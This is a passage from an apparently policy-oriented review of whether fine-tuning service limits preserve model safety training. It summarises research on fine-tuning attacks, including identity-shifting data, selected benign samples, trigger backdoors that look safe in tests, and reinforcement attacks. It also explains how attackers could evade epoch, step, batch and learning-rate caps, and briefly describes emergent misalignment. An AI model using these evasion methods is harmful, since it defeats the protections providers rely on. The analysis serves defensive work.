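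Part of the contrast, though, comes from how many examples the model sees in each epoch. One epoch of the 100-example file shows it as many examples as ten epochs of the identity-shifting file. Qi and colleagues did not vary the number of epochs for the ten explicitly harmful examples, so we can't tell from their results how much a cap would have weakened that version of the attack. The Llama 2 results are also a reason not to rely on a cap of three epochs, because the identity-shifting data had done most of its damage by then.

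GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and OpenAI now tests tuned models before customers can deploy them, so these rates don't reliably predict how attacks would fare on current services. They are still the clearest evidence that an attack can need very little training.

### Five steps compared with 390

The researchers report every setting for the Llama 2 experiments, so an attack can be compared with an honest job on the same model. With ten examples and a batch size of 10, each epoch is a single step, so the ten-example attack took five steps. Any one weight can move by at most roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, which is 0.00025 here.

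The honest job used Alpaca with safety-related examples removed, which left about 50,000 examples. It used the officially recommended settings of one epoch, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002. That takes about 390 steps, so the ceiling on weight movement is about 0.0078, or 31 times the ceiling for the attack. The honest job raised the harmfulness rate to 16.1%, and the attack raised it to 50.0%.

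| Job on Llama 2 | Steps | Learning rate | Most any weight can move, roughly | Harmfulness rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 3 epochs | 3 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 54.2% |
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 5 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 25 | 0.00005 | 0.00125 | 80.3% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 115 | 0.00002 | 0.0023 | 12.1% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | about 390 | 0.00002 | 0.0078 | 16.1% |

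If a provider limited movement to just under 0.00025 to stop the ten-example attack at these settings, the Alpaca customer would have to stop after 12 steps, when the model had seen about 1,500 of the 50,000 examples. A limit loose enough to let the Dolly job finish would also allow the 50-example attack, which raised the harmfulness rate to 80%.

The second-to-last column shows ceilings, and the ratio between the actual distances is probably smaller than 31 to 1. The gradients from 50,000 varied examples point in different directions and partly cancel out, while those from ten similar examples point in much the same direction at every step. But a provider that caps learning rate and steps is setting the ceiling, so the ceilings are the relevant figures for this kind of limit. Capping the number of steps alone has the same problem, since 5 steps is far fewer than 115.

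### An epoch cap does not limit the number of steps

An attacker can get around an epoch cap by copying examples within the file. If the file contains ten copies of each of ten identity-shifting examples and the batch size is 10, one epoch takes ten steps, the same as ten epochs on the original file.

If the provider deleted exact copies, the attacker would have to reword them. A language model can easily write 100 variations on ten short conversations. An attacker who can choose the batch size could instead set it to 1, so that ten examples give ten steps per epoch instead of one. A cap of three epochs would then allow 30 steps, and under Adam each of them can move a weight about as far as a step averaged over ten examples.

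To limit the length of training, a provider has to count steps directly, multiply the count by the learning rate and keep a running total across successive jobs on the same model.

A cap like that might be more useful if the developer has already trained the model to resist attack. Booster does this by training the model so that later fine-tuning on harmful examples lowers the loss more slowly. *Antibody* compared Booster with its own method, which adds a second defence during the customer's job. As the number of epochs rose from 10 to 100, the share of harmful answers climbed steeply for the Booster model but stayed below 10% for the model with both defences. With the standard 1,000 examples and batch size of 16, that is 630 to 6,300 steps. The paper notes that defences applied before fine-tuning may fail against a large number of steps or a high learning rate.

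So a provider could measure how many training steps its hardened model withstands and cap customers' training at that number. A step cap is more useful for this than for stopping attacks on an unprepared model. However, the tests behind this idea used mostly harmless files, and the standard file was 20% harmful. An attacker could submit an entirely harmful file, which would presumably break the defence in fewer steps.

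### Is longer training on ordinary data less safe?

When an honest customer fine-tunes a model, using fewer epochs doesn't necessarily preserve more of its safety training. Qi and colleagues found the reverse, if anything. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one epoch, then fell to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. For Llama 2, the corresponding rates were 0.3%, 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. The researchers suggest that the longer jobs overfitted, so the models fit the training data too closely and got worse at other tasks, including answering harmful requests.

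Other researchers have found the opposite. In a 2024 experiment, Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on school mathematics problems, and harmfulness generally rose with the number of epochs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, and in their own runs harmfulness either rose or stayed high.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of comparisons. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless examples in English and translate them into eight other languages. They then trained six small open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, on each version, and measured how many of 440 harmful requests each trained model fulfilled in English and in the language of training.

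One epoch was often enough for the attack to work. The 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 fulfilled 30.2% of the English requests before training and 65.5% after one epoch on the English examples. Training for three epochs instead of one usually made little difference to the English results. When the researchers tested models in the language of training, longer jobs sometimes lowered the share of requests fulfilled, most clearly for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. They tried five epochs in a limited number of cases, and the share often dropped to zero.

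A provider should not take that as a safety improvement. Hawkins and colleagues think the models had lost their abilities and could no longer give a useful answer to any request, harmful or not. Their settings were fairly aggressive, with adapters scaled by a factor of eight (α/r = 8). With a scaling factor of two, one epoch on the English examples raised Gemma's rate to 44.1% instead of 65.5%. Models trained more gently might take longer to collapse.

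The same loss of ability could explain part of the decline that Qi and colleagues saw, since their harmfulness rate counts only answers given the highest harmfulness score. A muddled or incomplete answer to a harmful request would not be counted. Llama 2's decline from 16.1% to 13.0% is only about ten answers out of 330 and may be random variation. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift a model's score by nine percentage points.

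In all these studies, much of the damage is done by the end of the first epoch. After that, the models sometimes get slightly less safe and sometimes get too incompetent to be dangerous. A one-epoch cap is therefore weak protection for an honest customer with a large file, because a single epoch may already take hundreds of steps. A cap of four or five epochs might stop customers from ruining their models, but that would improve quality more than safety.

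### Minimum and maximum dataset sizes

A maximum file size usually limits the amount of training, but it does nothing against an attacker who needs only ten examples. It doesn't help much against an attacker restricted to harmless data either. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* when they searched the Dolly and Alpaca datasets for the most damaging examples.

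They started from the idea that harmful examples are outliers for a safety-trained model, and that some harmless examples might be outliers too. To find them they calculated each example's self-influence, which is the squared length of its gradient. A high value means that training on the example would change the model's loss on that same example a great deal. The top 100 by this measure were mostly questions with answers a few tokens long. Training on very short answers did weaken refusals, but it left a model that replied to everything in a word or two. The researchers therefore changed the score to favour longer answers:

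score = log(self-influence + 1) + log(answer length in tokens + 1)

They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 100 highest-scoring Dolly examples and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful the model's answers to harmful requests were. The average rose from 1.18 before training to 3.71, slightly higher than the 3.55 they got by training on explicitly harmful examples. Training on 100 random Dolly examples gave an average of 1.21, and training on the whole dataset, which is nearly 150 times as large, gave 1.61.

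Another way of choosing examples gives similar results. In 2024, He and colleagues picked harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 of them produced an attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

When Guan and colleagues varied the number of selected examples, the damage peaked at between 50 and 100 examples and then gradually declined. A cap of a few hundred examples would therefore still allow the attacker's most effective file. The decline doesn't show that large files are safe, because the examples were ranked and larger selections included lower-scoring ones, which the researchers suggest diluted the damaging ones.

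A minimum dataset size would force the attacker to dilute those examples, but they can still make a model more harmful when diluted. Guan and colleagues also tested this. They replaced 20 of the 2,000 Dolly examples in a file (1%) with selected ones, and the tuned model was noticeably more harmful than one trained only on random examples. The effect was stronger with small batches.

They also tested an attacker who runs two jobs, the first with the 100 selected examples and the second with 2,000 ordinary ones. Most of the harm survived when the second job used more Dolly data. Less of it survived when the second job used questions about clinical notes, and it faded faster at higher learning rates. If a service lets customers continue training a tuned model, an attacker could therefore train in the harm first and add the useful skill later.

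A high minimum dataset size would also exclude honest customers who have only a few dozen good examples, and it gives everyone more steps per epoch.

A limit on dataset size could help with accidental contamination. In one experiment in *Antibody*, a fifth of the training file was harmful and the rest was school mathematics problems. Larger files made the tuned model better at mathematics and also more harmful. A company that trains on unfiltered customer conversations is in roughly this position, because each additional thousand conversations brings in more harmful ones.

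The experiment does not show whether file size itself caused the harm. At the standard settings of 20 epochs and a batch size of 16, a file of 1,000 examples contains 200 harmful ones and takes 1,260 steps. Doubling the file roughly doubles both the harmful examples and the steps. A cap on file size would reduce the harm, but also some of the accuracy the customer was paying for. Filtering out the harmful fifth would avoid that loss, to the extent that the filter could find it.

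### Does the number of harmful examples matter, or their share?

Any minimum dataset size relies on the assumption that harmless examples weaken the effect of harmful ones. Padding a file with harmless examples protects the model if damage depends on the harmful share of the file, but only makes the job longer if damage depends on the number of harmful examples.

Experiments at a fixed file size show that more contamination is worse, but they cannot separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share, because the two rise together. In *Antibody*, ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 examples produced harmful answers 2.1% of the time when the file was clean, 10.7% with 50 harmful examples, 15.6% with 100, and 27.9% with 250. *GradShield* (2026), a study of a data filter, tested 1,000-example files that were up to 90% harmful. At 90%, the attack success rate without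 the filter was 97%.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. The training files for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model contained harmful requests with the trigger, each paired with a harmful answer; an equal number without the trigger, each paired with a refusal; and a varying amount of ordinary instruction data. Each job ran for one epoch.

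Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference to how often the trigger worked. In a file with 100 poisoned examples, that increase cuts their share from about 9% to 0.1%. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and saw the same pattern, although that model needed more poisoned examples.

This may be partly because padding spreads the poisoned examples over more steps. In a related experiment on continued pretraining, Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same batches. They suggest that a model must be trained on poisoned data for a certain number of successive steps to learn the behaviour. If so, 100 harmful examples scattered among thousands of harmless ones could each have more effect than they would in a file of their own.

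The order of the data did matter. When all the poisoned examples came first, it took about 100,000 clean examples afterwards to reduce the attack's success rate to nearly zero. When they came last, 20 poisoned examples were no longer enough, but 100 were. Spreading them evenly through the job worked best, so a provider that shuffles the file gives the attacker the most effective arrangement.

Adding harmless data can make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on only these lists still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the user's message mentioned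 Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the extra steps did not cause the change.

Their explanation is a simple regression model. Suppose the model's tendency to show the trait is

trait = a × (task is present) + b × (trigger is present)

In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data fixes only the sum a + b = 1. If training happens to link most of the trait to the task, b stays small and the trigger has little effect in other kinds of request. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which forces a towards 0 and b towards 1.

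With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and vanished when all were. A more safety-relevant experiment used 970 examples of a model gaming a test, with a system prompt telling it to do so. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the file, the rate was 16%.

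Clarke and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples still mattered. In an experiment with archaic bird names, 600 poisoned examples in a large file made a model adopt a 19th-century persona 77% of the time, compared with 8% for 100 examples in a file of the same size. A provider therefore can't judge the risk from either the number or the share of poisoned examples alone. The strengthening effect also requires a trigger and clean data that closely resembles the poisoned data; unrelated instruction data did not produce it. Explicitly harmful examples work without this effect. Still, a provider that requires customers to submit more data can't rely on the extra examples to make the rest less dangerous.

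Dilution does work when the added examples are refusals. Qi and colleagues mixed such examples into their 100-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 of them and to 23.0% with 100. Adding 10 to the identity-shifting attack cut its rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. An attacker would not include these examples, so the provider would have to add them to every job, which goes beyond limiting what the customer can set.

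A trigger gets around much of that protection too. Qi and colleagues added three nonsense words to the end of each of the 100 harmful requests and mixed in 100 safety examples without them. The resulting model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on harmful requests without the three words, low enough to look safe in a standard test, and 63.3% on the same requests with them.

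## How much does a lower learning rate or larger batch protect?

A lower learning rate can prevent half or more of the safety loss that ordinary data causes, and a larger batch helps too, but less. Capping the learning rate also weakens some deliberate attacks, but others succeed at rates lower than most honest customers would want.

### The same data at different settings

Qi and colleagues repeated their one-epoch Alpaca job on Llama 2, whose harmfulness rate had started at 0.3%, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches:

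| Batch size | Steps, roughly | Harmfulness rate at learning rate 0.00002 | Harmfulness rate at learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,125 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,560 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the rate by less than half. There was no clear difference between batch sizes of 64 and 128, whose results differed by one answer out of 330 at the lower learning rate and nine out of 330 at the higher.

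Capping the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps limits how far any weight can move, but these results suggest that a provider would also need to cap the learning rate itself. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 16, a weight can move at most about 0.06. That is three times the limit for a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128, yet the job did less damage (23.6% compared with 34.2%). Steps computed from 16 examples are noisier, so more of the movement probably cancels out.

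Batch size has also mattered in attacks with very small files. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He and colleagues tested 100 school mathematics problems chosen for their resemblance to harmful examples. Batches of 10 or 20 did much more damage than batches of 50. With 100 examples, a batch size of 10 gives ten steps per epoch and a batch size of 50 gives two, which may explain much of the difference. Guan and colleagues saw the most damage from their 100 selected examples at batch sizes between 10 and 20. They also found that harm levelled off at learning rates above 0.00005.

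### Can a model learn the task more slowly and stay safe?

A model trained at a low learning rate might stay safe only because it has learned very little. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving the slower jobs extra epochs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and batch sizes from 16 to 256. After each job they measured attack success rate by keyword matching and utility with MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4o scored answers out of 10.

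Lower learning rates and larger batches made the model safer at similar utility. Even with extra epochs, the large-batch jobs took fewer steps. Five epochs at a batch size of 256 take 285 steps, while one epoch at a batch size of 16 takes 900. Evidently, fewer than 900 steps were enough to reach a similar score.

The researchers also varied gradient accumulation, in which the software adds up the gradients from several batches before it changes the weights. Accumulating 20 batches of 16 bases each update on 320 examples, which is practically the same as using a batch size of 320. Accumulation also made the model safer. A provider that sets a minimum batch size should therefore count all the examples that contribute to each update.

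The learning rate also changed the effect of training for more epochs. At 0.00005, the attack success rate stayed high regardless of the number of epochs, but at 0.00002 it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with no loss of utility. This may be one reason studies disagree about whether longer training on ordinary data makes a model less safe.

With the best combination of settings, the attack success rate after training on Dolly was 4.62%, compared with 15.96% at the standard settings. For Alpaca, it fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. A GPT-4o judge also rated the retuned models safer, with the average score for Dolly falling from 1.59 to 1.34 on a five-point scale.

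These figures are for the best of many runs, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trial and error is expensive. Few customers would test a model's safety after every attempt, but a provider could do the search once for each model and make the resulting settings the default.

Their tests of other models show a bigger weakness. All the models in this table were trained on Dolly. The plain requests come from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, and the disguised requests come from WildJailbreak, a collection written to trick models into complying.

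| Model | Plain requests, standard settings | Plain requests, best settings | Disguised requests, standard settings | Disguised requests, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 16.0% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 63.5% | 13.3% | 83.1% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3, 3 billion | 49.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% | 65.7% |

Better settings stopped most of the plain harmful requests that had succeeded before, but about half or more of disguised requests still worked. The retuned Llama model would probably refuse a student who stumbles into a dangerous topic, but it would often answer someone who knows a few jailbreaks.

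### How low is low enough?

Huang and colleagues recommend that providers use a learning rate of 0.00001. They safety-trained Llama 2 themselves, then fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples. At that rate, the model learned its task well and its harmfulness did not rise much. In one of their tests, the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, which is easy for a language model. A harder task might need a higher rate.

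A model with weaker safety training may not be safe even at a low learning rate. *DataRx* (2026) compared three models on seven ordinary tasks, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. Mistral, initially the least safe of the three, became considerably less safe even at the lower rate. Earlier studies may have underestimated the danger by combining well-protected models with cautious settings. *DataRx* also warns that customers may choose a higher rate because it makes the model more accurate at their task, without knowing how it affects safety.

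### Averaging the weights

Providers could also change how training runs instead of restricting the customer. Kim and colleagues kept a second copy of the model, which started at the original weights and held a running average:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

η sets how slowly the average follows the training. The method aims to keep the model close to weights with which it still refuses harmful requests, and needs no extra safety data. With this method, the attack success rate was 2.70% for Dolly and 3.08% for Alpaca, lower than with the best settings. On disguised requests, it protected Llama 2 and Phi-3 further, but for Qwen it was slightly worse than the best settings.

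In the tests on Dolly, an η of 0.25 gave the 2.70% result, while 0.01 gave 10.19%. At 0.4 the model never complied, but its MT-Bench score dropped from 4.46 to 3.29. Updating the average every ten steps instead of every step removed most of the benefit.

The formula doesn't make clear why the method works so well. Each update multiplies the original model's share of the average by η. At 0.25, that share is below one millionth after ten steps, and the average is practically the same as the current weights. If the software instead continued training from the averaged weights, each step would be a quarter shorter, which is equivalent to lowering the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.000015. That change seems too small to explain the result. Other researchers should reproduce the result before a provider relies on it.

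In a simpler version, Kim and colleagues mixed the finished model's weights with the original's. An equal mix brought the attack success rate below 3% while utility stayed fairly steady. For a LoRA adapter, an equal mix amounts to halving the scaling factor after training. Mixing would help honest customers whatever settings they had used, but an attacker who knew about it could train the model further to compensate.

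Gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients before each step, had a smaller effect, lowering the attack success rate for Dolly from 15.96% to 9.62%.

### Harmful data at a low learning rate

Kim and colleagues also tried their approach on the ten identity-shifting examples, which teach the model to call itself an obedient agent. The attack success rate was 45.77% with standard settings and 0% with the best settings, and the MT-Bench score was 3.03 with both.

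MT-Bench measures general conversation, so the equal scores are consistent with a retuned model that adopted the persona and still refused harmful requests, or with one that barely learned the ten examples. The provider would accept either outcome here, because the file teaches nothing useful. But an attacker would not choose the safest settings, and if the provider imposed them, the attacker could add epochs or use explicitly harmful examples. A minimum batch size would be particularly weak protection, because the attacker could make up for the lost steps by duplicating the ten examples.

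*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides a stronger test because it uses explicitly harmful data and a range of learning rates. The researchers gave a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights ordinary safety training, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. By default, the attack ran for 2,000 steps at a batch size of 4, or eight passes through the data. Another model scored the answers to harmful requests from three test sets, and only answers with the top harmfulness score counted as successful attacks.

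| Training method | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 8.9% | 73.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.1% | 79.9% |

With a rank-32 adapter, capping the learning rate at 0.00001 would have stopped this attack almost completely. The learning rate made far more difference than the rank. A larger batch also helped, though much less. With full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the attack success rate was 51.1% at a batch size of 4, 37.4% at 8 and 31.9% at 16.

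The low learning rate did not hurt the model's performance in mathematics. After the rank-32 attack, the model solved 16.0% of test problems at a rate of 0.00001 and 9.0% at 0.00005. But at the lower rate it may not have learned all it could from the data. A version of the model with extra protection against attack solved 29.6% after full fine-tuning at 0.00001, but 16.6% with the rank-32 adapter. Thinking Machines found that LoRA generally needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, so 0.00001 is very low for an adapter.

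An attacker might therefore get around the cap by training for longer. Five times as many steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could move the weights roughly as far as the original attack did at 0.00005. That would take 10,000 steps, or ten epochs on the same file at a batch size of 1, and OpenAI accepts up to 50 epochs.

The paper does not test a longer attack at the low learning rate, so we cannot tell how much of the gap more steps would close. Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests that they might close much of it, because most of the harm there appeared only after the first 60 steps. A cap on the learning rate would need at least a cap on steps as well.

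Caps may be more useful on a model that the developer has hardened against fine-tuning attacks. The same paper proposes a method called PATCHER, which repeatedly simulates an attack, records how it changed the weights, and trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests with that change added. The simulated attacks used a learning rate of 0.00001. Against full fine-tuning at that rate, PATCHER cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 20.9%, but at 0.00005 the reduction was only from 79.9% to 64.4%. A provider could cap customers' learning rate at the level its hardening was built to withstand, although an attack success rate of 20.9% is still high.

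### Attacks at one millionth

In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried even lower learning rates. They used full fine-tuning on 4,000 harmful examples for two epochs at a batch size of 16, or 500 steps. They also tested reinforcement-learning attacks, in which the model trains on its own scored answers. The table gives the share of 313 dangerous requests that received a harmful answer and the model's accuracy on school mathematics.

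| Model | Attack | Learning rate | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | None | – | 5.8% | 89.4% |
| | Supervised | 0.000001 | 30.0% | 87.6% |
| | Supervised | 0.00001 | 65.5% | 33.2% |
| | Supervised | 0.00005 | 68.1% | 49.4% |
| | Reinforcement | 0.000001 | 78.6% | 89.2% |
| Ministral, 8 billion weights | None | – | 20.1% | 73.0% |
| | Supervised | 0.000001 | 69.0% | 74.2% |
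| | Supervised | 0.00001 | 64.9% | 70.4% |
| | Supervised | 0.00002 | 70.9% | 43.2% |
| | Reinforcement | 0.000001 | 83.7% | 75.0% |

For Qwen, a strict cap on the learning rate would make supervised attacks less effective. At a rate of one millionth, the attack produced fewer than half as many harmful answers as at the higher rates. But the higher rates badly damaged the model's mathematical ability, which would matter to an attacker who wants help with something difficult.

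A provider that hosted Ministral could cap the learning rate far below what most customers need and still not stop the supervised attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.000001 as at 0.00002, the rate recommended for fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary data, and the model's performance in mathematics did not suffer.

### Does a cap work on reinforcement fine-tuning?

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and a way of scoring answers, but not the answers. The model writes several answers to each request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Feng and colleagues had the model write four answers to each request and scored them with a small classifier that gives more harmful answers a higher score.

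Their main method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (answer's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three refusals score 1 and one harmful answer scores 5. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so each refusal has an advantage of −0.58 and the harmful answer has an advantage of 1.73. Training makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusals less likely. When the model next sees a similar request, it is a little more likely to comply, so more harmful answers are produced and rewarded.

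The reinforcement attack was the most effective on both models in the table, and it left their mathematical ability almost intact. One plausible reason is that the model trains on text it wrote. A supervised attack trains the model to imitate someone else's answers, including their style and mistakes, while the reinforcement attack mainly changes which of its own possible answers it gives.

The difference is greater when the harmful task requires expertise. Feng and colleagues rewrote questions about hazardous knowledge to give each one an openly malicious purpose. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model answered 65.3% of them correctly after the reinforcement attack. After the supervised attack, it answered 52.1% correctly at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 11.8% at 0.00005.

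The attack needed fewer than 100 steps, and its effect levelled off after about 80, so a cap on steps would have to be lower than that to make much difference. At a learning rate of one millionth, 100 steps can move any weight by at most roughly 0.0001, less than half the maximum for Qi and colleagues' five-step attack on Llama 2.

A lower cap on the learning rate would also make legitimate reinforcement fine-tuning harder. Feng and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics with the same general method, and one millionth is the default learning rate in the training software they used. An attacker therefore does not need an unusual setting that the provider could prohibit.

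Feng and colleagues ran these attacks on their own machines, but their threat model includes hosted services from OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines. A host could still screen the requests in the training file, but it would find no harmful answers there because the model generates them during training.

Their proposed defence, TokenBuncher, changes the model before customers can train it. It lowers the entropy of the model's answers to harmful requests, which means that one next token is much more probable than the rest and the answers vary less. If all four answers are nearly the same refusal, their scores are nearly the same, and training has little difference to learn from. The defence also adds small random changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so that an attack that makes them more likely tends to produce nonsense.

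After the standard reinforcement learning attack, the protected 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the dangerous requests, compared with 78.6% without protection. Extending the attack to 500 steps raised the rate only to 1.9%. Training on requests hidden in role-play and invented scenarios was more effective, raising the rate to 14.1%, until the researchers added some of that material to the defence. Starting with supervised training and then switching to reinforcement learning restored some harmful behaviour but damaged the model's general abilities.

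### Why one cap cannot fit every model

A single maximum learning rate for all of a provider's models would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Feng and colleagues had to lower their top rate for Ministral because training at 0.00005 left the model unusable. Qwen models of similar size remained usable at that rate, though with reduced abilities. Ministral also lost its safety training at a rate that affected Qwen much less.

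Model size does not provide a simple rule either. Kim and colleagues tested rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and between 0.00000002 and 0.000002 on a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. The highest rate for the smaller model was a fifth of the lowest rate for the larger one. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, the default attack, at a learning rate of 0.00001, succeeded 51.1% of the time on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and 76.8% on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model.

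The training method matters at least as much. At the learning rate where the rank-32 attack succeeded 1.3% of the time, full fine-tuning succeeded 51.1% of the time on the same model. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also change the effect of a given learning rate. With full fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 55.7% with RMSProp and 7.1% with Muon.

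A provider would therefore have to set a separate cap for each combination of model, training method and optimiser, and retest the caps whenever it released a new model. A learning-rate multiplier with a maximum would make this fairly easy to offer, because the provider can vary the hidden base rate between models while showing customers the same scale.

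## Do smaller adapters or fewer trainable layers make attacks harder?

Limiting the size of a LoRA adapter does little to stop a deliberate attack, and very small adapters can make some kinds of misbehaviour spread further. Limiting which layers customers can train helps mainly when a few harmful examples get into the training data by accident.

Several experiments seem to show that smaller adapters make safety training harder to undo, which is plausible because they have fewer trainable parameters. However, the effect of an adapter's rank is easy to confuse with the effect of larger training steps.

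### Evidence that smaller adapters do less damage

When Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Dolly's everyday instructions, the attack success rate was 16.0% after full fine-tuning and 3.7% after LoRA. Full fine-tuning with the best settings they found had a rate of 4.6%, slightly higher than LoRA's. But the LoRA model still complied with 44.4% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 57.5% for the model given standard full fine-tuning.

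Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to smaller changes in the weights, but the learning rate may be the real reason. LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so if the LoRA job ran at the researchers' usual rate of 0.00002, the training was very weak.

Two other studies found more harm at higher adapter ranks. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning of image generators weakened safety less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and that the damage grew as the rank rose from 4 to 16. In *Poison with Style* (2026), an attack that taught a coding model to write programs with security holes worked better at each higher rank between 4 and 32.

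Whether a low rank helps also depends on the attack. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested ranks from 4 to 512. Higher ranks made models more vulnerable to backdoors but less vulnerable to corrupted data meant to lower their overall performance.

### Rank or step size?

The most LoRA can change any one weight depends roughly on α, the learning rate and the number of steps, not on the rank. But many people set α equal to the rank, so larger adapters get a larger α. At the same learning rate and number of steps, a rank-128 adapter can then change each weight roughly four times as much as a rank-32 adapter.

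Researchers who compare ranks using the same training recipe are also comparing step sizes. To separate the two effects, they would have to tune the learning rate for each rank. *Poison with Style* used one standard recipe for all ranks, so larger steps could explain some of the extra damage at higher ranks. In the attacks used to test PATCHER, raising the learning rate fivefold did far more damage than quadrupling the rank.

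An attacker who is limited to a low rank can raise the learning rate to compensate, if the provider allows it.

### Small adapters can still undo safety training

LoRA attacks can succeed with very little data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate to above 70% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and to between 72% and 79% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

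An attacker doesn't need to adapt the whole model either. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a single layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights. This undid the model's safeguards in as few as 70 training steps, or about 420 examples at the researchers' usual batch size of 6. The adapter's settings were ordinary, with a rank of 8 and an α of 16.

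The researchers counted an attack as successful once a classifier judged more than 60% of the model's answers harmful. They also stopped any run in which the model's ability to predict ordinary text fell sharply, so gibberish is unlikely to explain the result. Seventy steps seems to be close to the best case for the attacker. When they compared learning rates on the same model, LoRA attacks took an average of 193 steps at 0.001, 236 at 0.0005 and 580 at 0.0001. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth about tripled the length of the attack but did not prevent it.

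Even rank 1 can be enough, as it was for all eight of the adapters that Lu and colleagues trained on harmful data.

These results make sense if refusing is a fairly simple behaviour to switch off. With a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row of numbers, a, and B is a single column, b. For an input x, the adapted matrix produces

W′x = Wx + α(a · x)b

The adapter can only add more or less of one fixed pattern, b, to the output. But that may be enough for an attacker, because a model that can already answer a dangerous question has to be trained only to stop refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity.

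### When a smaller adapter makes things worse

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example misbehaves in unrelated conversations. In a standard demonstration, researchers train a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. When asked about other topics, the model then sometimes gives misogynistic answers or expresses a wish to destroy humanity. A customer could cause this by accident, such as by training on a large collection of badly written code.

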